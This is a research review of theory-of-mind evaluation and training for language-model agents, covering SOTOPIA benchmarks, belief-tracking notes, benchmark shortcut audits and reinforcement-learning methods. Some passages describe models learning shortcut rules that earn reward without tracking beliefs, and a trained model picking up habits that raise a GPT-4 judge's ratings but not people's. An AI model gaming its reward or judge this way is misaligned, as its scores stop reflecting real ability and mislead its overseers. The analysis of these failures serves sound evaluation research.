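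On SOTOPIA-hard, with GPT-4o as the partner, adding predictions raised the goal score for most pairings of an agent with a predicting model, by up to 18%, but some pairings stayed about the same or got worse. Being good at conversation didn't make a model better at prediction. GPT-4.1 was a much stronger agent than Llama 4 Maverick without predictions, but the scores with the two models as predictors were almost identical, at 6.34 and 6.36. Llama 4 didn't always benefit from predictions that helped other agents.

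When o1 was the agent and o3 made the predictions, scores improved more in competitive scenarios than in cooperative ones. This makes sense because a seller can often guess that a buyer will resent a pushy offer without knowing the buyer's limit. In the mutual-friend game, a model that predicts Bob's answer to a question has to make it up, so it still needs to ask him, though the prediction could show that the question is worth asking.

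Shangguan and colleagues had GPT-4o describe what the partner probably believes, wants, intends and feels before each turn. The model then drafted several replies and chose between them by scoring each for empathy, how well it served the agent's goal, and consistency with the agent's character. The average goal score rose to 7.92, which closed about 60% of the gap between AGENTS and SCRIPT modes. The agents also kept their secrets better than in either of those modes.

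It's unclear how much the guesses contributed, because choosing the best of several drafts would probably help without them. The researchers tested a version without the guesses but reported only its effects on speech and emotional expression. Their human raters saw a much smaller improvement in how well characters achieved their goals, from 3.76 to 3.88 out of 5.

### Meetings with private messages

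A goal score doesn't show whether an agent shared the right facts, asked for the right ones or just argued well. *SOTOPIA-TOM* (YS, Wang and colleagues, May 2026) scores these behaviors separately. It has 160 workplace scenarios, each with three to five agents who hold different facts. In one, a manager, a human-resources officer and a finance officer plan layoffs. The human-resources officer has to help the others choose a date without revealing that a particular employee is on protected leave.

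Agents can post a message for everyone or send a private one to selected colleagues. Each agent receives its own facts, a list of which ones it may share and which it must keep secret, a general objective, and a directory of who is likely to know about what. It has to infer from its objective which facts it needs to obtain, and only the judge model, GPT-5.2, receives the correct list.

The judge's findings go into four measures, each between 0 and 1:

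- *Disclosure* is how well agents followed their sharing lists, including the choice of channel.
- *Inquiry* is the share of needed facts that agents requested from the right colleague through the right channel.
- *Efficiency* is how early agents received the facts they needed.
- *Violations* is the number of serious leaks divided by the number of private facts.

The overall score for a scenario is

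(disclosure × inquiry × efficiency × (1 − violations))^(1/4)

so a zero for any of the four factors makes the whole score zero.

YS and colleagues compared a basic prompt with three alternatives. The first was a checklist that made the agent review its progress, choose a channel and check for leaks before it spoke. The second was a "coach", a separate call to the same model before every turn. The coach reread everything the agent had seen and wrote a note of up to 150 words about what the others wanted, what they believed about the agent and about each other, and who might be trying to extract secrets. It kept no memory between turns.

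The third was a belief record that lasts for the whole conversation. For each colleague, it lists what that person knows, doesn't know, wants and thinks about the agent. It also tracks which facts the agent has shared, which it has received and which it still needs. After each turn, the model updates the record from the new messages alone. The model doesn't have to reread the whole conversation, but a mistake can stay in the record until the end, whereas the coach starts afresh every time. Both methods need an extra model call on every turn.

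| Model | Overall: basic | Overall: coach | Overall: belief record | Inquiry: basic | Inquiry: coach | Inquiry: belief record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.153 | 0.319 | 0.402 | 0.153 | 0.183 | 0.274 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.397 | 0.477 | 0.511 | 0.183 | 0.221 | 0.249 |
| GPT-5 | 0.526 | 0.621 | 0.605 | 0.216 | 0.288 | 0.278 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.379 | 0.484 | 0.560 | 0.211 | 0.253 | 0.320 |
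| Qwen3-235B | 0.196 | 0.298 | 0.327 | 0.134 | 0.161 | 0.186 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.239 | 0.289 | 0.302 | 0.159 | 0.165 | 0.206 |

Both methods raised every model's overall score, and the belief record raised it most for every model except GPT-5. The weakest model gained most. With the basic prompt, GPT-4o's agents exchanged little useful information, and the record made them share more and much sooner. Across all six models, the share of conversations where nobody learned anything they needed fell from 15.5% to 4.7%. Such conversations get an overall score of zero, so part of the improvement comes from getting agents to talk about the right things at all.

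Sharing more didn't lead to more leaks. The coach cut GPT-4o's violations from 9.2% to 1.9% and Llama 4's from 24.3% to 6.7%. For GPT-5, though, the checklist worked better, lowering violations from 8.1% to 3.8%, compared with 5.5% with the coach and 7.6% with the belief record. A strong model may benefit more from a reminder to check its message than from an analysis of its colleagues.

### Low scores for asking

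Inquiry remained between 0.13 and 0.32 for every model and method. In 79.8% of the cases where agents failed to request a needed fact properly, they never asked for it. In about 10% they asked the wrong colleague, and in about another 10% they used the wrong channel.

Low inquiry lowers the overall score. With the coach, GPT-5 averaged 0.776 for disclosure, 0.288 for inquiry, 0.986 for efficiency and 5.5% for violations. Putting these averages into the formula gives 0.68, slightly above the published 0.62, which is an average over separate scenarios. If inquiry were perfect and nothing else changed, the formula would give 0.92.

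But the inquiry score somewhat overstates the problem. If a colleague volunteers a fact before the agent can ask for it, the agent gets no credit for that fact, even though asking would now be pointless. This matters most for GPT-5, whose near-perfect efficiency means that it received many of the facts it needed almost immediately. A fairer measure would count only facts the agent still lacked when it had a chance to ask.

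Even so, the agents missed chances to ask. Across the six models, they got most of the facts they needed either within about four rounds or not at all. Conversations lasted 18 rounds on average, so there was usually time to ask for the rest. Human players did much better in a small comparison on five scenarios, scoring 0.78 for inquiry and 0.84 overall and leaking nothing. They obtained facts more slowly than GPT-5, with an efficiency of 0.67. GPT-5 is more than a year old, and newer models might ask more.

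### Notes about others and notes about oneself

Keeping a belief record makes an agent take notes as well as think about other people. To separate the effects of the two, YS and colleagues gave GPT-4o a version of the record with the same lists of facts shared, received and still needed, but replaced the entries about the agent's colleagues with entries about its own next actions, obstacles and strategy. Both versions had the same length limit, and the agent updated them equally often.

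| Measure (GPT-4o) | Notes about the agent's own plans | Notes about others' beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.329 | 0.402 |
| Disclosure | 0.472 | 0.542 |
| Inquiry | 0.332 | 0.274 |
| Efficiency | 0.315 | 0.447 |
| Violations | 0.071 | 0.027 |

The basic prompt scored 0.153 overall, so the notes about plans produced about 70% of the belief record's improvement. Not all of that share is due to note-taking, because the basic prompt also lacked the explicit advice to offer facts and ask for missing ones. The entries about colleagues account for the remaining 30% or so. They helped GPT-4o decide what to tell people and what to withhold, as expected, since both decisions depend on what the listener already knows.

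However, the notes about plans worked better for getting the model to ask for information. Both versions listed the facts still needed, so the difference may come from the list of next actions, which makes finding a missing fact a task. This is one result from one model, but the checklist result is consistent with it. GPT-4o's inquiry rose from 0.153 to 0.250 with the checklist, which told agents to ask directly for what they needed and included no analysis of other people. It reached only 0.183 with the coach, which did analyse other people.

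Another reason records do little to get models to ask questions is that the model itself lists the facts it needs, working from a general objective. If a manager doesn't realise that protected leave could affect a layoff date, the record will omit the leave and still look complete. Similarly, Ackerman found that models that could judge what a teammate knew often missed gaps in their own knowledge.

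In the mutual-friend game, Alice can write a perfect record of everything said so far and still have 16 candidates. The record helps her decide what to ask once it includes a line such as "Bob's friends' employers: unknown" and a plan to ask about them. YS and colleagues didn't test a record that combined such plans with notes about other people's beliefs. Their results suggest that combining the two might improve both asking and telling, but GPT-4o's best inquiry score, 0.332, was still less than half the human score.

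## Does training on questions about beliefs carry over?

Keeping notes on who knows what requires an extra model call on every turn, and the model can still get them wrong. Developers could instead try to train the model to track beliefs, using stories generated by a program. The program writes a story in which some characters miss an event, records who saw what, and adds a question about where a character thinks an object is. Because this record determines the correct answer, the program can mark thousands of replies without human help.

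Models trained on questions about beliefs become very good at the kind of question they were trained on. Whether they improve at anything else depends heavily on the stories used in training, because a model can answer many of the questions in popular datasets by following simple rules, without tracking beliefs.

### Making stories hard

Sclar, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Explore Theory-of-Mind*, built a story generator called ExploreToM. A language model first proposes characters, rooms, objects and containers that plausibly belong together. A program then builds a plot from a fixed list of actions. Characters can enter or leave a room, move or alter an object, or tell others something privately or publicly. They can also watch an event secretly or be too distracted to notice it. Each action comes with code that updates the state of the world and every character's beliefs, so if Beth salts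 an apple while Anne is out, the program records that Anne doesn't know. The correct answers to questions about the story come from this record rather than from a language model, and a human checker agreed with 99% of them.

The program looks for plots that a chosen model finds difficult. It extends unfinished plots a few actions at a time, starting with those that have the lowest value of

*f*(*s*) = *g*(*s*) + *h*(*s*)

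Here *g*(*s*) is the share of questions about plot *s* that the model answers correctly. The second term, *h*(*s*), is a small penalty for plots that are unlikely to meet the user's requirements, such as a certain number of characters. To calculate it, the program tries 50 random continuations and takes a tenth of the share that fail. If the model gets 40% of the questions right and 20 of the 50 continuations fail, *f* = 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.44. This kind of procedure is called A* search. For one type of plot, it found stories on which GPT-4o was right only 9% of the time. A language model can then turn the finished plot into ordinary prose, which makes the answers somewhat less reliable (the checker agreed with 89% of them).

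These stories can be hard for reasons other than beliefs. About half the questions have the same answer whichever character they ask about, so a reader only has to follow events. GPT-4o did worse on these questions (37%) than on those where the characters' beliefs differ (58%). The search finds whatever a model gets wrong, including cases where it loses track of an object.

Sclar and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 79,700 of these questions and their answers. Its accuracy rose from 68% to 95% on ToMi and from 30% to 59% on Hi-ToM, whose questions nest beliefs up to four deep. On FANToM it stayed near zero, perhaps because FANToM's conversations are much longer than the training stories. Training worked best when most of the plots required theory of mind, but at least 78% of randomly generated plots did not. Sclar and colleagues suspect that much ordinary training text, such as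 news articles, has the same imbalance.

### When harder questions become easier

In *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, Sarangi and Salam (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on questions with up to three nested beliefs. On Hi-ToM, the model's score rose from 65.8% to 73.3% on first-order questions and from 34.2% to 94.2% on fourth-order questions, which it had not been trained on. This result is strange because a model that had learned to reason about beliefs should still do worse on the deeper questions.

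Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, found a likely explanation in a shortcut for answering Hi-ToM questions. In one Hi-ToM story, five people are in a cellar with some corn in a blue chest. Jackson leaves, and then Charlotte moves the corn to a green crate while Benjamin is still there. The correct answer to where Jackson thinks Benjamin thinks the corn is would be the blue chest, because Jackson doesn't know about the move. A reader can also get this answer by taking the first person named in the question and giving the object's location when that person left. This shortcut gives the correct answer to 95% of all Hi-ToM questions, and 99% of the third- and fourth-order ones.

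What Jackson last saw is the right place to start, but the rule gives the wrong container if Benjamin left before the move and Jackson stayed to watch it, because Jackson would then know that Benjamin had missed it. The rule can score 95% only if such cases are rare in Hi-ToM.

Zhong and colleagues checked eight collections for shortcuts of this kind. They showed a language model a small sample of questions with answers and asked it to suggest rules that might work without any reasoning about minds. They then wrote each rule as a short program and ran it on other questions. A rule counted as a shortcut if it beat guessing (or always giving the most common answer) by at least 20 percentage points. They also measured how much surface features, such as the length of an option, reveal about whether it is correct:

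score = *I*(*Z*; *Y*) / *H*(*Y*)

*H*(*Y*) is the uncertainty about whether an option is correct, and *I*(*Z*; *Y*) is how much of that uncertainty knowing the feature *Z* removes. The score runs from 0 to 1. The audit flagged any collection that averaged 0.15 or more, and four of the eight failed.

| Collection | Rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Hi-ToM | Give the object's location when the first person named in the question left | 95% |
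| ExploreToM | Name the only or most prominent room, or the last container mentioned | 87% |
| ToMi | Name the last container if the question says "really" or "now", and the first if it says "beginning" | 75% |
| FANToM | Say that a person knows if their name appears in the excerpt, and reject any option that says the text "does not provide" the information | 86% where the rules apply |

The ToMi rule is a weaker criticism than the others. Naming the last container is the right way to answer a question about where the apple "really" is, since that is a fact about the world. The result shows that much of ToMi doesn't test beliefs, not that its belief questions are easy to cheat on.

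### Rewarding right answers

Zhong and colleagues trained their models with group-relative policy optimisation, a common form of reinforcement learning. The model reads a story and a question and writes eight responses, each with some reasoning followed by a final answer. A program gives each response 1 point for the correct format and 1 point for the correct answer. It then compares each response with the rest of its group:

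advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose all eight responses have the right format and two have the right answer. The two correct responses each get a reward of 2 and the other six get 1, so the average is 1.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The correct responses get an advantage of 0.75 / 0.43 = 1.73, which makes them more likely, and the others get −0.58, which makes them less likely. A limit on each update removes the incentive to change any response's probability too far at once. If all eight responses are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. An older method, proximal policy optimisation, needs a second network to estimate the expected reward, but this method uses the group average instead.

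The reward does not depend on the quality of the reasoning. A response that follows the Hi-ToM rule earns the same 2 points as one that works out who saw what. If the rule is right more often than the model's attempts to track beliefs, training will favor the rule.

### Practice on flawed stories

To see what models learn from such data, Zhong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on ExploreToM in three ways and tested it on ExploreToM and Hi-ToM.

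| Training on ExploreToM | Accuracy on ExploreToM | Accuracy on Hi-ToM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0 | 43.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 95.8 | 34.2 |
| Reinforcement learning, answer only | 96.1 | 34.0 |
| Reinforcement learning with written reasoning | 94.3 | 35.3 |

All three methods made the model nearly perfect on ExploreToM and about nine points worse on Hi-ToM. A 3-billion-parameter model did just as well on ExploreToM after training, which suggests that the task no longer required much ability. The written reasoning also became less logically consistent, with a judge model's average rating falling from 4.5 out of 10 before training to 1.0 afterwards.

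The drop on Hi-ToM is a little hard to interpret because Hi-ToM also has a shortcut, which conflicts with ExploreToM's. A model that had learned from ExploreToM to name the last container would wrongly choose the green crate in the story about the corn. Training may therefore have replaced one poor strategy with another, rather than damaging an ability the model had before.

The result also contradicts Sclar and colleagues, whose training on ExploreToM raised Hi-ToM scores by 29 points. The model that Sarangi and Salam trained on ExploreToM fell from 44.4% to 37.1% on Hi-ToM, which supports Zhong and colleagues. The results may differ because Sclar and colleagues trained on both finished prose and bare plots, which look much like Hi-ToM's terse stories, while Sarangi and Salam used only the prose. The studies also started from different models.

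Sarangi and Salam tried every combination of Hi-ToM, FANToM and ExploreToM as training data. Training on FANToM raised accuracy on its yes-or-no questions from 27.0% to 91.5%, but the same model did no better than before at listing everyone who knew a fact in the same kind of conversation. None of the seven trained models improved significantly on OpenToM, which they had not seen in training. They scored between 56.9% and 61.8%, compared with 59.2% for the untrained model when it reasoned step by step.

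### Practice on better stories

Zhong and colleagues then repeated the training on the four collections that had passed their audit. OpenToM contains stories about characters with likes and dislikes, and its questions cover attitudes as well as locations. ToMATO uses conversations, while MMToM and MuMA-ToM combine text with video. The table gives the accuracy of 7-billion-parameter models trained on part of each collection and tested on the rest.

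| Collection | Untrained | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenToM | 46.4 | 83.1 | 89.1 |
| ToMATO | 67.5 | 87.9 | 90.0 |
| MMToM | 45.0 | 74.3 | 83.3 |
| MuMA-ToM | 43.3 | 75.2 | 81.1 |

Prompting the model to filter the story with SimToM raised its OpenToM score only to 49.7%. Supervised fine-tuning achieved most of the gain from training, and reinforcement learning scored two to nine points higher. On OpenToM, both methods averaged 95.0% on first-order beliefs, but reinforcement learning scored 87.7% on second-order beliefs, compared with 77.3% for supervised fine-tuning.

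Reinforcement learning's advantage depended on the model writing out its reasoning. When the model had to answer straight away, reinforcement learning reached only 78.7% on OpenToM, below supervised fine-tuning. The supervised models were trained on answers alone. Zhong and colleagues didn't test supervised fine-tuning on examples of good written reasoning, because such examples are expensive to collect. The comparison therefore doesn't show that reinforcement learning would beat imitation if both included reasoning.

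Some of what the model learned carried over to harder questions and new settings. After training only on first-order questions from OpenToM, it scored 74.3% on second-order ones with reinforcement learning and 65.3% with supervised fine-tuning, up from 45.7% without training. When GPT-5 rewrote the stories to take place in hospitals, museums and airports, the model's score fell by about one point after reinforcement learning and by seven after supervised fine-tuning.

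Another test changed a word or two in each story, for example from "like" to "dislike", so that the correct answer changed too. A model that relies on a hidden regularity should keep giving its old answer. The changes lowered accuracy from 89.1% to 81.2% after reinforcement learning and from 83.1% to 66.0% after supervised fine-tuning. The test matters because an audit can find only the shortcuts that somebody thinks of, and Zhong and colleagues accept that others may remain.

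Carry-over to other collections was much weaker. Reinforcement learning on OpenToM raised the ToMATO score from 67.5% to 70.4%, about an eighth of the gain from training on ToMATO itself. Supervised fine-tuning on OpenToM lowered it to 56.8%. Reinforcement learning also raised the ExploreToM score from 62.0% to 71.0%, but ExploreToM's shortcuts make that gain harder to interpret. Good data and written reasoning seem to teach something that applies beyond a single collection, though most of the improvement is on questions similar to those used in training.

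### Lies, rules and graded reasoning

More recent studies have changed the stories, the form of the reasoning and the reward. *OSCTOM* (Srishty, Sakkhi and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train a program to write difficult stories. The program picks from 15 actions, including lies, double bluffs and one-way mirrors, and gets a higher reward when a set of small classifiers rates the story as more complex. The stories are meant to include situations where someone believes one thing and attributes a different belief to someone else, as Anna would if she had sold the car and knew that Tom hadn't heard. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 15,000 of these stories, starting with first- and second-order questions and moving up to fourth-order ones. They then tested it on four collections that were not in the training data.

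In Srishty and colleagues' own tests, Llama-3.1-8B scored 66.0% on FANToM without the new stories and 76.0% after training on them. This 10-point gain is uncertain, because the table lists the comparison model as the "base" version, while training started from the version tuned to follow instructions. Scores on ToMi rose from 64.3% to 79.5%, but scores on Hi-ToM fell from 67.8% to 65.3%. The headline comparison, between 76.0% on FANToM and 0.2% for the model trained on ExploreToM, is misleading. The 0.2% comes from Sclar and colleagues, whose model had scored 0.3% before any training, so they evidently used a much stricter way of scoring.

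FANToM's shortcuts also make the 76% result less impressive. On questions about whether someone knows a fact, a rule that only looks for the person's name is right 85% of the time. The model couldn't have learned this rule from FANToM because it wasn't trained on that benchmark. But training on the new stories might have made the model more likely to answer "yes" or "no" in general, which could change its score without improving how well it tracks beliefs.

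In *Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*, Sagimbayeva and colleagues (2026) tried to help models use a belief once they have inferred it. Their models write a single if-then rule before answering. In one story, Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk for a latte, and a coworker swaps the oat milk for almond milk while she is busy. A good rule would be that if Noor believes the pitcher contains oat milk, she will use it for the latte. The researchers trained the models on parts of Hi-ToM, ToMi, OpenToM and BigToM, which asks about actions as well as beliefs.

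On other questions from the same collections, Qwen2.5 models that wrote rules averaged 74.2%, compared with 67.0% for models that reasoned freely. But only the models that wrote rules had first been trained on a small set of example rules. Without this training, their advantage shrank to less than one point. On BigToM, the collection most relevant to using beliefs, models with at least 3 billion parameters gained at most 2.4 points from writing rules, partly because they already scored above 90%.

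The reward depends on the answer and the if-then format, but not on whether the rule is true. One very small model wrote "If Noah enters the patio, he will enter the bucket" and then correctly predicted where Noah would look for a sweater. A 14-billion-parameter model correctly answered the question about the corn using a rule based on the assumption that Benjamin had never been in the cellar.

Oh and colleagues did not hold out any whole collection. They tested transfer by giving GPT-4o-mini the rules together with the story. Rules from the larger models usually raised its accuracy, and those from the smallest lowered it. However, some rules contain the answer, such as one that ends with the conclusion that Noah will look in the bucket, so GPT-4o-mini may simply have copied it.

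Wu, Lei and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test of transfer in *Social-R1*. They trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on only 700 multiple-choice questions, which annotators had designed to resist shortcuts, and held out six other collections for testing. The reward covered the reasoning as well as the answer. One judge checked that the model noticed the relevant cues, interpreted them, worked out people's goals and only then chose an answer. Another scored whether each step fitted the story. Responses also lost reward if they were repetitive or too long. The table gives Qwen3-8B's accuracy.

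| Held-out collection | Before training | Reward for correct answers only | Full reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA (everyday social knowledge) | 77.3 | 77.7 | 77.5 |
| SimpleToM | 61.8 | 94.3 | 96.8 |
| EmoBench (emotions) | 59.2 | 69.7 | 70.1 |
| MotiveBench (motives) | 68.8 | 88.9 | 87.6 |
| Hi-ToM | 55.0 | 62.3 | 70.8 |
| TactfulToM (white lies) | 46.6 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

Rewarding correct answers alone produced about 86% of the average gain, so the choice of questions seems to have mattered more than the grading of the reasoning. The grading helped most on Hi-ToM. Some of the gain on MotiveBench may be accuracy that the untrained model lost by reasoning before it answered, because it scored 79.3% there when it answered directly.

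The jump in SimpleToM scores looks like the best evidence that training can close the gap between inferring a belief and using it, although a model that had simply learned to assume people don't know things would also score higher, because nobody in SimpleToM knows the key fact. Testing the model on stories in which Mary notices the mold before she pays would distinguish between these explanations.

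Training also changed how the model used the answer options. The untrained model often mentioned them more than five times at the start of its reasoning, as if looking for arguments for one of them. After training with the full reward, it rarely mentioned them until the end. Reasoning this way should help in conversation, where there is no list of options, but Wu and colleagues tested the model only on multiple-choice questions.

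### From answering questions to holding a conversation

In *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B on stories about beliefs, following Sclar and colleagues' approach, and also trained Llama with reinforcement learning. They replaced the main character's name with "I" to make the stories fit a participant's point of view. The trained models did better on existing belief tests. The researchers then had the models work through problems with simulated users and offer emotional support.

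| Task | Llama: untrained | Llama: fine-tuned | Llama: reinforcement learning | GPT-4o: untrained | GPT-4o: fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, physics and moral questions (% correct) | 71.4 | 69.6 | 70.8 | 83.2 | 83.3 |
| Mental health counselling (average rating) | 7.37 | 7.36 | 7.38 | 7.37 | 7.40 |
| Emotional support (average rating) | 7.45 | 7.39 | 7.39 | 7.36 | 7.47 |

Training produced no significant improvement in problem solving, and fine-tuning lowered Llama's physics score by 6.6 points. Training also brought no overall improvement on CollabLLM's document and coding tasks. In emotional support, GPT-4o improved slightly but Llama got worse, most of all on ethical conduct. Prompting GPT-4o to consider the user's perspective, or to anticipate what the user might need, raised its counselling rating more than fine-tuning did, to 7.58.

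The researchers also asked 100 people to talk to several versions about a personal problem, such as a job crisis, and rank the replies. The rankings showed no significant differences. The version of Llama trained with reinforcement learning came first 11.3% of the time, and the untrained version 19.2%.

Better training could still help despite these results. Someone who asks for help with a physics problem usually states it in full, so tracking their beliefs would uncover little hidden information. The fine-tuning also followed ExploreToM, and the models may have learned very little about beliefs because they could answer its questions using shortcuts. Zhong et al. and Wu et al. got better transfer from more carefully chosen questions, but neither group tested its models in conversation.

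Even with perfect stories, the training leaves out part of what a participant has to do. When a name is replaced with "I", the model can still read about the events that "I" missed. The training also never rewards the model for asking a question. Testing the same models on the mutual-friend game before and after training would be more direct than using physics problems, but Gong and colleagues didn't include a task of this kind.

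## Does training in conversations with hidden information work better?

Developers can train a model in conversations where each party has private information, rather than on questions about stories. They reward the model (the actor) for how its conversation with a partner turns out, as scored by a judge. Nearly every such method has raised scores. The best evidence that models learn to share information comes from cooperative tasks, where a program can calculate the value of each message. Models also improve at role play and bargaining, but much of that improvement may come from being more agreeable, playing more coherently or pleasing the judge.

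### Why the judge can see everything

A demonstrator who sees hidden facts is a poor teacher, because the model copies choices without the information behind them. A judge who sees the same facts does much less harm. The actor still chooses each action *a* using only the public history *h* and its own observation *o*₁, and the judge scores what it chose. Over many conversations, the action earns on average

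average reward(*a*) = Σ P(*o*₂ | *h*, *o*₁) × *R*(*a*, *o*₂)

where the sum runs over everything the partner's private observation *o*₂ could be. The action with the highest average is the best choice for someone who doesn't know *o*₂. In the mutual-friend game with 16 friends each, suppose a judge sees both lists and subtracts a point for every exchange. Naming friends straight away loses 8.5 points on average, and asking about employers first loses 5.5, so training favors the question.

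The judge's knowledge can still distort what the actor learns if developers keep only the best replies and train the actor to imitate them. Suppose the partner wants one of four things, all equally likely. The actor drafts four replies. Three each guess a different wish, and the fourth asks what the partner wants. A right guess scores 10, a wrong guess scores 0, and the question always scores 8, so a guess averages only 2.5. But in three conversations out of four, one of the guesses is right, and a judge who picks the best reply will pick that one. The actor then learns to guess three quarters of the time.

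Reinforcement learning that compares each reply with its group's average avoids this mistake, because wrong guesses lower the score for guessing. In the example, over many conversations, the question scores 4.1 points above the group average and each guess scores 1.4 points below it.

### Imitating conversations that the judge liked

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024) used a judge in this selective way in *SOTOPIA-π*, an early attempt to train models in SOTOPIA. They had GPT-4 invent new scenarios, play both characters in separate calls and rate how well each achieved its goal. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B on the better conversations, had the trained model talk to itself, and fine-tuned it again on the top fifth of these conversations in each scenario. The speakers couldn't see each other's goals, whereas Zhou and colleagues had used scripts written by a model that could see both.

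The researchers tested each model with GPT-3.5 as its partner in 28 conversations from 14 hard scenarios. GPT-4 and human raters scored the same conversations.

| Model | Goal score from GPT-4 | Goal score from people |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, untrained | 3.25 | 2.89 |
| After imitating GPT-4 | 4.82 | 3.55 |
| After also imitating its own best conversations | 5.71 | 4.29 |
| GPT-4 | 5.89 | 5.25 |

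Training closed 93% of the gap between Mistral and GPT-4 by GPT-4's ratings, but 59% by human ratings. GPT-4 had also chosen the training data, so the trained model had probably learned some habits that raise GPT-4's ratings but not people's.

The raters also scored how much new and important information each character gained, which is the closest of SOTOPIA's measures to finding things out. GPT-4's scores rose from 2.75 to 3.43 after training, but people's scores fell slightly, from 1.23 to 1.09. People did see large gains in the trained model's manner, finding it much more believable and better at maintaining relationships. A sample of 28 conversations may be too small to detect a modest gain in information.

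A score for a whole conversation also shows little about which utterances contributed to it. A well-chosen question and a clumsy remark get the same credit if they occur in the same successful conversation. In *Sotopia-RL*, Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025) therefore rewarded individual utterances during reinforcement learning. Each reward is a weighted sum of several measures. The main one is goal completion, supported by relationship maintenance and knowledge seeking. They report that rewarding individual utterances and combining several measures were both critical for stable and effective training.

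Rewarding knowledge seeking directly encourages a model to ask questions, whereas a score for reaching the goal rewards a question only if the answer helps. The risk is that the model learns to ask questions that merely look curious. No program can check whether a question in a social conversation was right, as one can for a step in mathematics.

### Training on guesses about the partner

Hwang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Infusing Theory of Mind into Socially Intelligent LLM Agents*, trained models to write a guess about the partner before speaking. Their method, ToMA, starts from the first few turns of a SOTOPIA conversation. The model writes two alternative paragraphs about its own state of mind and its partner's, and drafts two replies for each. A larger model plays the partner for up to four more turns, much as CollabLLM's simulated user does. Gemini then scores how well each character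 achieved its goal. The researchers keep every pair of paragraph and reply that led to an average score of at least 9, or the best pair if none did, and fine-tune the model to produce both the paragraph and the reply.

If the model could see the partner's goal when it wrote these paragraphs, it would have been copying the answer. The description of the method is ambiguous, because it lists "the agents' private social goals" as part of the input. The published prompt is fairly strong evidence that the model could not see the partner's goal, since it contains only the speaker's own goal and includes an instruction not to guess beyond the evidence. The judge's prompt contains one character's goal at a time, and the two resulting scores are averaged. The actor therefore seems to have had partial information, while the judging process used both goals.

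However, keeping the best of four drafts has the weakness described above. A draft that happened to name the partner's real goal would tend to lead to a better conversation, so the training data may contain more lucky guesses than someone reading the evidence carefully would make.

The researchers tested Qwen2.5-7B on 70 conversations from the hard scenarios, with the same version playing both characters and GPT-5-mini as the judge.

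| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Goal score |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 5.26 |
| Untrained, with a prompt to write guesses first | 5.86 |
| Trained on replies only | 5.70 |
| Trained on guesses only | 6.30 |
| Trained on both (ToMA) | 6.32 |

More than half of the improvement came from prompting alone. Training on guesses accounted for nearly all the rest, and training on replies as well added only 0.02. The smaller Qwen2.5-3B gained more from the combination, which raised its score from 5.42 to 5.88. These results suggest that writing about states of mind helps in conversation. The judge that scored them was different from the one that selected the training data, so it is less likely that the model had simply adapted to one judge's preferences.

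Hwang and colleagues don't report how often the guesses were right, although they could have compared them with the partner's real goal. The trained 7B model wrote more about its partner (82.4% of its statements, compared with 77.7% for the prompted version), and the 3B model wrote more about intentions and less about emotions. Writing more about a partner doesn't necessarily make the guesses more accurate. The paragraphs may also have worked as plans, as GPT-4o's notes about its own next actions did in SOTOPIA-TOM.

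Part of the gain depended on the partner. When both characters used ToMA, their average score was 0.46 higher than that of two prompted characters. When the 7B model talked to untrained partners of four different sizes, its own score was only 0.27 higher on average, ranging from no difference to 0.55. An analysis of the 3B model's successful conversations found that ToMA relied more on compromise, accommodation and offering solutions than the untrained model did. Training would encourage this behavior because the selection rule favors a high average of both characters' scores. Such behavior works well when two campers have to decide who gets a blanket, but it could lead a seller to accept too little.

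### Practice with a partner who never changes

ToMA's simulated partner is a fixed model, as are the partners in most other training of this kind. Wang and colleagues call the resulting problem static-counterpart mismatch, which they define as a model's average reward with its training partner minus its average reward with the partners it meets later. Suppose a seller practises on a buyer who agrees 80% of the time when told that an offer ends tonight, while other buyers agree 30% of the time. If a sale earns a reward of 1, the mismatch is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5.

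They also prove that

mismatch = Cov(*R*, 1 − *w*)

Here *R* is the reward for a conversation, and *w* is the probability that later partners would give the replies in it, divided by the probability that the training partner would. In the example, *w* is 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 for a sale and 0.7/0.2 = 3.5 for a refusal. The average of 1 − *w* is zero, so the covariance is 0.8 × 1 × 0.625 + 0.2 × 0 × (−2.5) = 0.5. A model's average reward falls most when its high rewards depend on replies that later partners rarely give.

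The IB-RL method trains two separate models at once by having them converse, and each receives a reward for its own role. IB-RL compares each reward only with rewards for the same role in the same scenario, and updates each model only on the words it wrote. The models share the dialogues, but neither learns from the other's reward or gradient (the calculation that determines how training changes a model's parameters).

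Two models that keep changing in response to each other can become unstable. To prevent this, the telesales version pairs one side with an older copy of the other in about 30% of training conversations, and updates the customer model half as often as the sales model. When the researchers removed both precautions, the sales model was producing repetitive templates well before the planned end of training.

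One of their two tests is Deal-or-No-Deal, a bargaining game in which the players divide a set of books, hats and balls. Each player sees only how many points the items are worth to itself. If they fail to agree, both get nothing. A program counts the points, so the models cannot improve their scores by pleasing a judge. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 games that ended in agreement, for versions of Qwen-3.5-9B.

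| Trained with | Training partner | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Copy of itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed Qwen-3.5-9B | 89.7 | 79.4 | 59.6 | 56.3 |
| A fixed DeepSeek V4 Pro | 86.4 | 88.4 | 86.4 | 46.2 |
| IB-RL, agent 0 | 97.4 | 94.8 | 98.4 | 71.9 |
| IB-RL, agent 1 | 97.4 | 92.9 | 92.7 | 70.6 |

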